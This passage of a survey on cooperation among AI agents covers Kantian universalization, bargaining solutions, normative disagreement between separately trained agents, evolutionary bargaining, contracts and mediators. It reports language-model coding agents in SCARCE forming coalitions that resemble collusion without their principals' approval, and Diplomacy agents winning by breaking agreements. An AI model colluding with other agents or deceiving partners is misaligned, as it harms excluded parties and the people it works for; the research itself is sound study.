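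Whether a Kantian agent can protect itself depends on how it states its maxim, according to *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (2026). In a small example, two agents have 20 tokens each, and every token contributed pays each agent 0.8. Agent 1 is Kantian and contributes 15, while agent 2 contributes nothing.

Suppose agent 2 contributes nothing, and agent 1 asks whether it would like both agents to halve their contributions. Only agent 1's contribution would change, and its payoff would rise, so it says yes. Repeating this reasoning leads it to contribute nothing. Now suppose agent 1 instead asks whether it would like both agents to halve the amount they keep. Agent 2 would then keep 10 tokens and contribute 10, and agent 1's payoff would rise from 17 to 24.5. Agent 1 says yes again and contributes more, but agent 2 still contributes nothing.

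The two questions describe the same game but lead to opposite behaviour. *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* argues more generally that choosing the scale is part of an agent's problem and can change the outcome. *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation* (2016) had observed that Roemer's equilibrium also depends on the status quo. Kantian agents built by two different designers could therefore fail to arrive at a shared rule.

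### When agents need different amounts

Roemer's multiplicative test doesn't require equal catches, although equality is the obvious answer in GovSim, where all the agents have the same goal and the same rights. Suppose each agent repeats its catch every month and expects to fish for many years. If the catches add up to 50, multiplying them all by more than 1 eventually destroys the stock, and multiplying them all by less than 1 wastes fish. No agent wants to scale all the catches up or down, so 10 each is an equilibrium, as is 30 for one agent and 5 for each of the others.

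Asking the question in words doesn't settle which rule to adopt either. Suppose three of the five agents need 6 tons a month and the other two need 16. "Take an equal share" is sustainable if everyone does it, and so is "take what you need", because the needs add up to exactly 50 tons. The agents that need less could favour the first rule and those that need more could favour the second, and both rules would pass the "what if everybody did that?" test.

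Either rule is safe if everyone follows it, but a mixture of the two is not. If each side followed its own rule, the three would take 10 each and the two would take 16 each, for a total of 62, and the stock would shrink to 76.

Loke recognises that agents with different payoffs may answer the Kantian question differently, as agents 1 and 3 would in the earlier choice between rules A and B.

An agent can also make its maxim too specific. Luke, one of the five fishermen in GovSim, could adopt the maxim "anyone called Luke takes 20 and everyone else takes 7.5". If everyone followed this, the lake would be fine. A designer therefore needs a further principle to decide which differences between agents a rule may mention. Banning all differences would go too far, because agents sometimes have to do different things. In another of Yuan and colleagues' tests, two agents got nothing whenever they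 picked the same target. Agents that reasoned alike kept colliding and finished the task in 41 per cent of episodes, while those that derived a division of labour from their labels finished in 99 per cent.

### Whether everyone needs the same code

Contractualism offers a way to choose between rules that all pass Kant's test. It ties right and wrong to what the people affected could agree to. In the example with unequal needs, an equal share would leave two agents 6 tons short and give the other three 4 tons more than they need. The two would have a serious objection to equal shares, stronger than any the three could make to "take what you need", which still meets their needs. A contractualist would probably choose "take what you need" for that reason.

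This takes more information than universalization does. The agents must know one another's needs, and an agent that needs 6 tons has a reason to say it needs 16. They must also agree on what counts as a reasonable objection.

Levine and the economic psychologist Michael Muthukrishna are taking up these problems in a project that the Centre for Human Progress describes in *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026). They plan to measure how reliably AI agents reason about rules and agreements, and to test which mechanisms from human societies help groups of agents cooperate. They cite contractualism as one standard for judging what agents do. Because a bad norm can last, they also plan to assess the norms agents settle on against explicit standards of fairness.

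An opposing view is that agents don't need to converge on one moral code, because human societies cooperate without one. The Centre for Human Progress cites a study of 15 populations, from Hadza foragers to wage workers in Missouri, in which people in larger communities were more willing to pay to punish unfair offers. On this view, agents that serve different communities should be able to follow different norms. A single code would impose one community's norms on the rest, and a mistake in it would affect every group at once.

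The fishery supports part of each position. Agents that share a lake need compatible limits on their catches, since two rules that would each be sustainable alone can destroy the stock when combined. But they don't need to agree on why the limit is right, and agents on another lake could divide their fish differently without harming anyone on this one. The case for a wider code is stronger when agents move between groups, as the bridging agents in the naming game did, or when one group's catch affects another group's water, though even then the agents need a common rule only for what they share.

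## Bargaining between agents with different ideas of fairness

Fishing agents with unequal needs could each defend a different division of the same catch, and they could not choose between these divisions by asking "what if everybody did that?" They can bargain instead. Game theorists describe a bargaining problem by its feasible set, which contains every combination of payoffs the agents could reach by agreement, and its disagreement point, which is the payoffs they get if they fail to agree. The agents have something to bargain over only if some agreement would leave all of them better off than the disagreement point.

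Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use a small example, an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky. Two agents choose at the same time, with these payoffs (agent 1's first):

| | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays S |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 plays S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Playing B together and playing S together are both equilibria and Pareto-optimal. Agent 1 prefers B and agent 2 prefers S. Each gets 0 if they fail to coordinate, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). The agents can also use a coin toss that both can see to play B with probability p and S otherwise. Agent 1's expected payoff is then 2 + 2p, and agent 2's is 2 − p.

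### Four solutions to one problem

A welfare function is a formula that combines the agents' payoffs from an outcome into one score for the group. Four are standard in bargaining theory. Below, v₁ and v₂ are the payoffs from a deal, d₁ and d₂ are the payoffs from disagreement, and m₁ and m₂ are the most each agent could get from any deal.

| Solution | Deal it selects | In the example | Payoffs |
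|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Largest (v₁ − d₁)(v₂ − d₂) | Fair coin toss | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Best deal with (v₁ − d₁)/(v₂ − d₂) = (m₁ − d₁)/(m₂ − d₂) | Fair coin toss | 3, 1.5 |
| Egalitarian | Largest value of the smaller gain, min(v₁ − d₁, v₂ − d₂) | Always S | 2, 2 |
| Utilitarian | Largest v₁ + v₂ | Always B | 4, 1 |

The Nash product is (2 + 2p)(2 − p), or 4 + 2p − 2p². It peaks at 4.5 when p is ½, compared with 4 when the agents always play B or always play S. Kalai–Smorodinsky makes the agents' gains proportional to the most each could gain, which is 4 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2. Agent 1 should therefore gain twice as much, so 2 + 2p = 2(2 − p) and p is again ½. The smaller gain is 2 − p, which is largest when the agents always play S. Always playing B maximizes the sum of the gains, 4 + p.

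All four solutions are Pareto-optimal and impartial, meaning that it makes no difference which agent carries which label. They differ on three other axioms:

| Axiom | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling one agent's payoffs doesn't change the deal | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Removing rejected deals doesn't change the deal | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
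| An agent doesn't lose when its own options improve | No | Yes | Yes | No |

John Nash proved in 1950 that his bargaining solution is the only one that is Pareto-optimal, impartial and consistent with the first two axioms in the table. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the second axiom with the third and derived a different solution.

Rescaling matters when separate companies set their agents' rewards. Suppose agent 2's designer multiplies all its rewards by three, so that B gives (4, 3) and S gives (2, 6). The utilitarian solution now selects S, because 8 is more than 7. The egalitarian solution now has the agents play B 80 per cent of the time, which gives each 3.6. Each principle now favours the agent it used to disfavour, although the agents' situation is the same. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions still select the fair coin toss. Anyone who wants to add up or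 equalise rewards must therefore first explain how one agent's units compare with another's.

To illustrate the second axiom, suppose the agents may play B at most half the time. The fair coin toss is still possible, and the Nash solution still selects it. But agent 1's best possible payoff has fallen from 4 to 3, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lowers agent 1's payoff to about 2.57 and raises agent 2's to about 1.71. Whether that is a fault depends on whether an agent's best possible payoff should count towards what it deserves.

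The Nash solution can leave an agent worse off when its own options improve. If agent 2's payoff from B rises from 1 to 1.4 and nothing else changes, the Nash solution selects B every time, and agent 2's payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.4. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky it would rise to 1.625. Stastny and colleagues state the monotonicity axiom behind Kalai–Smorodinsky more strongly, so that no improvement may leave any agent worse off, but Kalai–Smorodinsky doesn't satisfy that version. If agent 1's payoff from B rose from 4 to 6 in the original example, agent 2's payoff would fall from 1.5 to about 1.43.

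The utilitarian formula also ignores the disagreement point. If agent 2 could earn 1.5 on its own, the formula would still select B, and agent 2 would reject it.

### Agents trained apart

Some games with conflicting interests are easy to resolve. If the payoffs were (3, 2) for B and (2, 3) for S, a fair coin toss would give each agent an average of 2.5, and no other outcome would rank higher under any of the four solutions. Welfare functions can also rule out unreasonable demands. If the choice were between (15, 10) and (1, 11), agent 2 would get slightly more from the second, but that outcome has a lower total, more inequality and a lower minimum payoff.

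The difficulty arises when several outcomes are reasonable and each is supported by a principle. Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement when designers train their agents separately on incompatible welfare functions. If agent 1 is utilitarian and agent 2 egalitarian, agent 1 plays B, agent 2 plays S, and both get 0. If agent 1 is instead egalitarian and agent 2 utilitarian, agent 1 plays S and agent 2 plays B. Both still get 0, even though each is insisting on the outcome that is worse for itself, so selfishness isn't necessary for bargaining to fail.

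Stastny and colleagues tested two learning algorithms that other researchers had designed to bring about cooperation. In LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, an agent allows for the fact that its partner is learning too. Agent 1 updates its parameters θ₁ by

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here V₁ and V₂ are the agents' expected payoffs, ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to each agent's parameters, and δ and η set the sizes of the learning steps. The first added term is an ordinary learning step towards a higher payoff. The second estimates how agent 1's change would alter agent 2's next learning step, and how much that would help agent 1. It's a form of opponent shaping, and it contains no welfare function.

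The other algorithm, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, does use a welfare function. The agent maximises it to learn a cooperative policy for both players, and also learns a punishment policy that minimises the partner's reward. It cooperates until it detects the partner profiting from a deviation, then punishes for a while. The original version used the utilitarian welfare function, which is the sum of the two agents' rewards. Stastny and colleagues also trained agents on an inequity-averse function, which subtracts a penalty for the gap between the two agents' recent rewards.

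The agents played four games:

| Game | More than one reasonable outcome? | Temptation to defect? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | No | Yes |
| Coin Game | No | Yes |
| Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Yes | No |
| Bargaining version of the Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

In the Coin Game, each agent has its own colour. It gains 1 for any coin it takes and loses 2 when its partner takes a coin of that colour, so both do best by leaving each other's coins alone. In the bargaining version, two coins appear at once. The agents can collect the first only by stepping on it together, which yields the highest total but benefits one agent more. The second belongs to a single agent. An inequity-averse pair would occasionally let the agent that gains less from the shared coins take the second kind of coin without retaliation.

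Self-play tests an agent with the partner it trained with, while cross-play tests it with a partner trained separately. In the two social dilemmas, agents generally still cooperated in cross-play. Each dilemma has only one cooperative outcome, so agents that learn to cooperate in separate runs learn to reach the same outcome.

In the two bargaining games, cross-play scores fell slightly when the agents had the same welfare function and steeply when they had different ones. LOLA agents also did poorly in cross-play. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, some pairs had learned to play B and others S, so agents from pairs with different conventions could not coordinate. Each pair had settled on its convention by chance, as the berry agents had with colours.

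Tit-for-tat did not help in either game. In Bach or Stravinsky, an agent that insists on a different option from its partner gains nothing by doing so, so the partner sees no defection and keeps playing its own option. In the bargaining Coin Game, the agents instead mistakenly punished partners that were only following a different idea of fairness.

The Coin Game provides weaker evidence for LOLA than for tit-for-tat. Nearly all LOLA agents learned a roughly egalitarian policy in that game, so the ones that Stastny and colleagues labelled "utilitarian" differed only slightly from the others, and pairing the two types caused few additional failures.

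### Accepting more than one standard

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. They gave the tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. The agent starts with one of these functions and draws again from the set if its partner seems to be following a different one. It punishes only if the partner's behaviour fits none of the functions in the set and amounts to defection.

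In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, the two agents failed to coordinate only when they accepted no function in common. Suppose both agents accept both functions and redraw one at random after every failed round. They have an even chance of matching each time, so they lose one round on average before they agree. They are equally likely to end up at B or S, so their average payoffs are close to 3 and 1.5, the same as a fair coin toss would give.

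In the bargaining Coin Game, 0 means that cooperation failed, and 1 means that the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two welfare functions:

| Row agent accepts | Partner accepts utilitarian only | Partner accepts inequity-averse only | Partner accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

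Making one agent flexible raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible. The same two incompatible functions also scored 0.92 with the roles reversed. This is probably because an inequity-averse agent in the favoured role allows its partner to take extra coins, which a utilitarian partner doesn't do, while a utilitarian agent in the favoured role treats taking them as theft. So agents can hold different principles without conflict if neither does anything the other forbids.

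### The price of flexibility

A flexible agent that meets an inflexible one ends up following the inflexible agent's rule. This gives designers a reason to leave acceptable functions out of the set. Ignoring the first few failed rounds, the designers of agents 1 and 2 face this choice:

| | Agent 2 accepts both | Agent 2 insists on S |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 accepts both | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Agent 1 insists on B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

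Each designer would like to insist on one function while the other accepts both, but if both insist, both get nothing. This is the game of chicken again. Stastny and colleagues state that neither agent ends up worse off when one of them adds functions to its set. That is true when the partner has a single fixed function, but with a flexible partner, agent 1's payoff would fall from 4 to 3 if it became flexible too.

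They also prove a limit that applies however the agents are built. Suppose each agent plays its part of the equilibrium it prefers, agent 1 the utilitarian one and agent 2 the egalitarian one. Agent 1 can't get more than 2 from this mismatch. If it could, an agent 1 in the egalitarian equilibrium, where it earns 2, would gain by switching to its utilitarian policy, so the egalitarian outcome would not be an equilibrium. By the same argument, agent 2 can't get more than 1. If two policies do better than (2, 1) when they meet, at least one agent can exploit the other. Letting the agents exchange messages doesn't remove the limit.

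Without special care, two agents with different welfare functions can do much worse. Sanctions sustain a norm when everyone has the same norm in mind, but if these agents answer any deviation with permanent punishment, each will sooner or later see the other as the offender, and neither will stop punishing.

Designers might instead agree on how to resolve disagreements, which Stastny and colleagues call a higher-order norm. But designers could disagree about that too. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to discuss which axioms a solution should satisfy. Their agents couldn't do this, since they chose from a short list of functions and followed a fixed procedure for switching between them. The agents also knew each other's rewards, but a company has reason to keep its agent's rewards secret or misreport them.

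### How learning can select a division

Agents that know nothing about each other's payoffs can still reach a bargaining solution. Peyton Young showed this in *An evolutionary model of bargaining* (1993), using a game in which two players each demand part of a resource. Both get what they asked for if the demands total no more than the resource, and otherwise both get nothing. With 10 units to divide and possible demands of 3, 5 and 7, the pairs that add up to 10 (3 and 7, 5 and 5, 7 and 3) are all equilibria.

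In Young's model, players come from two large populations, such as landlords and tenants. In each period, a player from one population meets a player from the other. Each sees only what the other side demanded in a random sample of recent encounters, and makes the demand that would have earned the most on average against that sample. Occasionally a player errs and demands something else.

Without errors, any division could last forever, because once every recent record shows a split of 7 and 3, no agent expects to gain by demanding anything else. Rare errors occasionally overturn a convention. In the very long run, the populations spend nearly all their time at the division that takes the most errors to overturn, which theorists call stochastically stable.

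Suppose players can demand any whole number of units, and some players on one side mistakenly demand one too many. Players on the other side can keep their usual demand and get nothing whenever they meet such a player, or they can demand one unit less and be sure of getting it. Players who usually demand 7 units lose a seventh of their payoff by giving one up, so they lower their demand when over-demands make up a seventh of their sample. Players who usually demand 3 units don't lower theirs until over-demands make up a third.

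| Division | Over-demands that make the larger side give way | Over-demands that make the smaller side give way |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 20% | 20% |
| 6 and 4 | 17% | 25% |
| 7 and 3 | 14% | 33% |
| 8 and 2 | 12.5% | 50% |

The side with more gives way after fewer over-demands, so unequal divisions tend to move towards equality. Small differences in this threshold have large effects when errors are rare. In a sample of 20 encounters, a player with 7 units gives way after 3 over-demands, and a player with 5 after 4. If each demand has a 1 per cent chance of being a mistaken over-demand, about 1 sample in 1,000 contains at least 3 of them, but only about 1 in 23,000 contains at least 4.

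The connection with Nash appears when payoffs aren't simply the number of units. Let u₁(x) be one side's payoff from x units and u₂(10 − x) the other's payoff from the rest. For a small step δ, the first side gives way when over-demands make up δu₁′(x)/u₁(x) of its sample, and the second when they make up δu₂′(10 − x)/u₂(10 − x). A division is hardest to overturn when these two fractions are equal, which is also where the product u₁u₂ is largest. The populations therefore settle on the Nash solution with a disagreement point of 0. If the first side's payoff were its share and the second's were the square root of its share, the second side would get a third of the resource.

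Better information also helps, because a player with a small sample mistakes a couple of errors for a trend and gives way too soon. If one side samples 20 encounters and the other 10, and payoffs are proportional to units, the better-informed side ends up with two-thirds. Cleverness matters less than information. *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model* adds players that anticipate the other side's reply and respond to it. They sometimes gain an advantage, but the Nash solution remains the only long-run outcome if everyone is equally well informed.

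### The errors help decide the result

The Nash solution doesn't emerge from every learning process of this kind. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2009), in *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, studied contract games, where two players must name the same contract or get nothing. Their example has three contracts:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract 0 | 5 | 60 | 300 |
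| Contract 1 | 12 | 20 | 240 |
| Contract 2 | 36 | 1 | 36 |

Contract 0 is the Nash solution. Contract 1 is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because 12/20 equals 36/60, the ratio of the groups' best payoffs.

If players make mistakes at random, learning selects contract 1. Some members of group 2 will mistakenly ask for contract 2, which is very bad for them but attractive to group 1. When 12 per cent of group 2 make this mistake, group 1 does better by abandoning contract 0. At least 25 per cent of a group must make mistakes before players abandon contract 1.

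Naidu and colleagues thought this unrealistic, since employees don't accidentally demand lower wages. In their version, players deviate only towards contracts that would benefit their own group if everyone adopted them. Group 2 gets less under contract 1, and leaves contract 0 for it only when 75 per cent of group 1 insist. Group 1 moves from contract 1 to contract 0 when 71 per cent of group 2 insist, and in the long run learning selects contract 0, the Nash solution. Smaller groups also do better under these deliberate deviations, because a small group is more likely to have enough members pressing for change at the same time by chance.

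Stastny and colleagues' game is also a contract game, but the kind of error doesn't affect its long-run outcome. If the populations are of equal size, B and S are each overturned when a third of one population errs blindly, or when two-thirds err deliberately. In the long run, the populations would spend half their time at each convention, with average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. This matches the fair coin toss only on average over very long periods, and any particular agent might spend its whole life under a convention that favours the other side.

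Other assumptions about mistakes can lead to different divisions. In *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017), players make a mistake less often when it would lose them more payoff, which yields new bargaining solutions for the demand game. Learning can therefore select a division that no one has judged fair, and the result may depend on how the agents explore, which a designer may have set for unrelated reasons.

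Meaningless labels can also produce unequal divisions. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) reports that in the simple game with demands of 3, 5 and 7, a population is more likely to evolve the equal split than an unequal one. *Persistence of discrimination* (2017) revisits a model by Axtell, Epstein and Young in which groups differ only by an arbitrary tag and players remember encounters with each tag separately. In some runs, one group came to demand the high share from the other, which demanded the low share in return. Axtell and his colleagues interpreted this as the emergence of classes. Errors might eventually restore an equal division, but perhaps not within the agents' lifetimes.

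### More than two parties

With three or more agents, some of them can make a deal that leaves out the rest. Suppose three agents can earn 12 together and nothing alone. The Nash product is v₁v₂v₃, and the solution gives 4 to each. But if agents 1 and 2 could earn 10 as a pair, they would do better to leave, since the equal split gives them a total of only 8. The Nash product doesn't account for this because its disagreement point includes only what each agent gets if the three fail to agree, not what a smaller group could earn.

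Game theorists call a division stable if no group could do better by itself, and they call the set of all stable divisions the core. In the example, a division of 5 for agent 1, 5 for agent 2 and 2 for agent 3 is in the core, provided the other pairs can earn no more than 7.

Sometimes the core is empty. Suppose any pair can earn c without the third agent. A stable division must give every pair at least c. Adding up this requirement for the three pairs counts each agent's share twice, so 2 × 12 ≥ 3c. If c is more than 8, no division is stable. Whatever division the three agree on, some pair could earn more on its own, and the agent left out can then offer one of that pair a better deal. Fairness principles don't end this cycle unless the agents value them more than a better deal.

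Economists have extended Young's approach to such cases, for instance in *Adaptive Play in Multiplayer Bargaining Situations*. The over-demand calculation above doesn't apply directly, because an over-demand between two players leaves both without a deal, while in a larger group the others may be able to exclude the greedy player and continue.

### Language-model agents among strangers

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a contest at the 2024 machine learning conference NeurIPS that tested how language-model agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Concordia is a text-based simulator in which a "game master" program describes what happens after each agent acts. In its scenarios, fruit merchants haggle over prices, friends choose a pub, workers decide whether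 to strike, villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show play small games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Twenty-five teams submitted agents that all ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only through the code they wrote around it, such as memory and planning steps. The organisers tested each agent in scenarios and with partners that its designers hadn't seen. In "resident" tests, copies of the agent formed the majority, and a few others followed a different strategy. In "visitor" tests, the agent joined a majority of others and had to fit in with them.

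The average score was 0.426 on a scale from each scenario's lowest possible score (0) to its highest (1). Only five agents clearly beat the organisers' baseline, a "rational agent". Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for negotiation, persuasion, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline most in their ability to persuade.

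The result is weak evidence of what agents can do now, because the model was small even for 2024. Several teams also reported much better scores on the practice scenarios, so some agents may have overfitted to them. The scoring is a more basic limit for studying normative disagreement. The organisers decided in advance which strategies counted as cooperative, and Smith and colleagues say this let them avoid comparing one agent's welfare with another's. Concordia therefore tests whether agents can find a cooperative outcome with strangers, but not how they choose between several such outcomes when there is a principled case for each.

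### Coding agents that share one machine

That choice comes up repeatedly in *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026). Five agents each try to rebuild a program from its executable file and documentation. They must share one machine to inspect the original, compile code and run tests, and only one agent can use it at a time. In the standard setting, each agent has 25 minutes per task and 1,000 credits to bid for time on the machine.

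Before each turn on the machine, the agents state which queue position they want, how long they need and what they bid, and give their reasons. They may send one another private messages, and then submit a ballot, which the scheduler uses to set the order. Their instructions make bids the main basis for deciding. Each agent works through up to four tasks in a row and can write notes to itself.

Agents in this auction developed their own rules. One agent proposed breaking ties by task number, because everyone could apply that rule without further discussion, and another later cited it as established practice. Kumar and colleagues call a rule or commitment an emergent institution if the agents devised it themselves and it outlasts the round in which they made it.

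Several of these practices resemble solutions in bargaining theory, although Kumar and colleagues don't make the comparison. Putting the shortest job first minimises total waiting time, as a utilitarian would want. Letting an agent that is about to miss its deadline go ahead of a higher bidder protects the agent in the worst position. Taking turns serves the same purpose as a fair coin toss.

The table shows the percentage of negotiating rounds in the first task in which three language-model judges found each behaviour:

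| Model | Trading favours | Forming a coalition | Making a rule | Yielding for the group's sake | Shortest job first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 14 | 19 | 5 | 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 | 27 | 5 | 3 | 26 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 16 | 5 | 6 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 29 |
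| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Favours and coalitions appear almost only among the newer large models. They also depend on memory, and both disappeared when GLM-5.3 agents could remember nothing beyond the current round. Agents that could remember earlier rounds sometimes kept a promise even when it left them worse off. One explained that a commitment has to hold in such cases to count as a commitment.

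Deadlines affected the bidding much as the theory would suggest. An agent short of time loses more if a negotiation fails, and in the first two tasks, GLM-5.3 agents close to their deadline bid an average of 101 and 131 credits, against 46 and 39 for the others. In the third task, the urgent agents bid only 70 and the others 225. An agent that can no longer finish gains nothing from a deal, and some agents explained that a slot was now worthless to them. In the fourth task, the two groups bid similar amounts.

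In the GLM-5.3 runs, extra money gave an agent only a temporary advantage. An agent that started with 500 more credits than the others won first place in 45 per cent of rounds while it still had most of its budget, but in only 11 per cent after it had spent more than two-thirds of it. With other models, the advantage sometimes lasted.

Coalitions make negotiation among more than two parties different from negotiation between two. In 2 to 6 per cent of rounds with three of the models, coalition partners gave the slot to one of their own over an outsider with a similar claim. Kumar and colleagues liken a standing agreement to alternate to bid rotation, in which companies secretly take turns winning contracts. Such an agreement may look like fair turn-taking to the two agents in it but like collusion to the other three. None of the people the agents work for had approved it.

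Kumar and colleagues haven't established whether these arrangements helped or harmed the group, for example by changing how many agents missed their deadlines. In each run, all five agents used the same model, so the experiment corresponds to self-play. Agents from different companies might have incompatible ideas about whether price, need or speed should come first, and agents running on cheaper models might be unable to join the coalitions. Even among identical agents, the partnerships often broke down into bidding wars late in a run. The agents had no enforceable contracts, so either side could break a promise.

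## Contracts and mediators that make a rule binding

A contract could have made the coding agents' promises to one another binding by attaching payments to their actions. A mediator acts on the agents' behalf, so they have no chance to defect.

### How a contract changes the payoffs

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Before playing, the agents sign a contract under which a lone defector owes the cooperator 3.

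| Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Agent 1 defects | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 |

Each agent now earns more by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any payment above 2 would have this effect, because 2 is the most an agent can gain by defecting. Both agents also have a reason to sign, since each can expect 3 with the contract and 1 without it.

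The contract allows defection and works by moving payoff from one agent to the other. These transfers don't reduce the group's total payoff, whereas zapping in the berry game lost the group time and points.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, define a contract as payments that depend on the situation and the agents' actions and always add up to zero. One agent proposes a contract, and any agent can veto it. They prove that if the proposer has a wide enough range of possible contracts, the agents achieve the highest possible total payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no agent gains by deviating at any point in the game, which rules out threats that agents would have no reason to carry out.

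The proof also shows who benefits. Let W be the highest possible total payoff and Vⱼ what agent j would get without a contract. The agent that makes the proposal ends up with

W − (the sum of Vⱼ over all the other agents)

In the example this is 6 − 1 = 5. Agent 1 can add a clause that charges agent 2 a fee of 2 for signing. Both then cooperate, and agent 1 ends up with 5 and agent 2 with 1, which is what agent 2 would have had without a contract. The Nash bargaining solution would give them 3 each. A contract can therefore enforce an unequal division as easily as an equal one, and being the only agent who can make an offer is a large advantage.

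### How a mediator works

A mediator is a third party that acts for the agents who delegate to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. A navigation system that chooses routes for many drivers is a rough analogy. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator could cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone.

| Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2 delegates | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
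|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 delegates | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Agent 1 cooperates | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Agent 1 defects | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Agent 1 never earns less by delegating than by making another choice, and it earns more by delegating if agent 2 delegates too. The mediator lets an agent commit to cooperating if and only if the other agent does, as the 2020 agenda called for.

This arrangement needs no payments, so it can work where agents have nothing to transfer. But its guarantee is weaker than a signed contract's. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

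### Reinforcement learners that sign contracts

In early experiments, learned contracts fixed the agents' actions instead of their payments. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Anthony and colleagues, 2020) used a game in which three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player gives one of these chips to another player or discards it. The player with the most chips at the end gets a payoff of 1, and tied winners share it. If everyone discards, each player gets a third. If two players swap chips, they get a half each and the third player gets nothing, but each of the two would do better by taking the other's chips and giving none.

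Ordinary reinforcement learners all learned to discard their chips. Hughes and colleagues then let each player propose a pair of actions to another player, one for each of them. When two players proposed the same pair, the game blocked all their other actions. Two agents that could make these proposals learned to swap chips and consistently excluded a third agent that could not.

In another version, an agent that didn't do what it had promised within six steps lost 1 point. This was harder to learn, because an agent could also avoid the penalty by never signing. Agents acted almost at random early in training, so they broke many contracts and learned not to sign. The researchers had to push agents into signing randomly chosen contracts some of the time to get past this stage.

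Christoffersen and colleagues point out that contracts over actions have a limit. In the cleaning game, no agent would agree to clean the river while another ate all the apples. A contract with payments lets the agent that eats pay the agent that cleans for each square of river it cleans. They trained groups of 2, 4 and 8 agents to propose and accept such contracts. In the cleaning game and a similar harvesting game, their method did about as well as, or better than, a single controller that chose every agent's actions and had the same amount of training.

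Agents can also learn how to divide a team's reward. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) found that agents forming binding teams split the reward roughly according to the Shapley value, which measures how often adding an agent turns a losing team into a winning one.

### What happens when agents can break agreements

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory. They negotiate before each round and then all move at the same time, and the rules let them break any agreement. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, added negotiation to agents that already played well without it, starting with binding agreements.

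In the more successful of the two protocols, each agent offers every other agent a deal that specifies both sides' next moves. Each agent then picks one deal from those it has made or received, and a deal takes effect if both sides pick it. To judge a deal, an agent simulates how the next round might go and looks for a high Nash product, calculated from each side's estimated chance of winning with and without the deal. These agents won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate. With a simpler protocol, in which agents could only agree not to attack each other, they won at most 56 per cent more often.

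Kramár and colleagues found that when agreements were no longer binding, agents that broke them won almost three times as often as agents that never did. They then made the honest agents retaliate against any agent that broke an agreement with them. Once most agents retaliated in this way, simple agreement-breakers won less often than agents that kept their agreements.

An agreement-breaker built to adapt to this retaliation did best by breaking agreements very rarely, and it still had a slight advantage over the agents that retaliated. Retaliating against a broken agreement also leaves the retaliator worse off, so agents that kept learning might stop doing it. Retaliation made breaking an agreement an offence under a norm, but it also brought back the problem of who should bear the burden of punishing offenders.

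### CoopEval's four mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, compared contracts and mediators with two mechanisms that bind nobody:

- Repetition: the same agents play again and again and see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
- Reputation: agents meet new partners each round and see their partners' records. A short form shows only the partner's own recent games, while a long form also shows what the partner's earlier partners had done.

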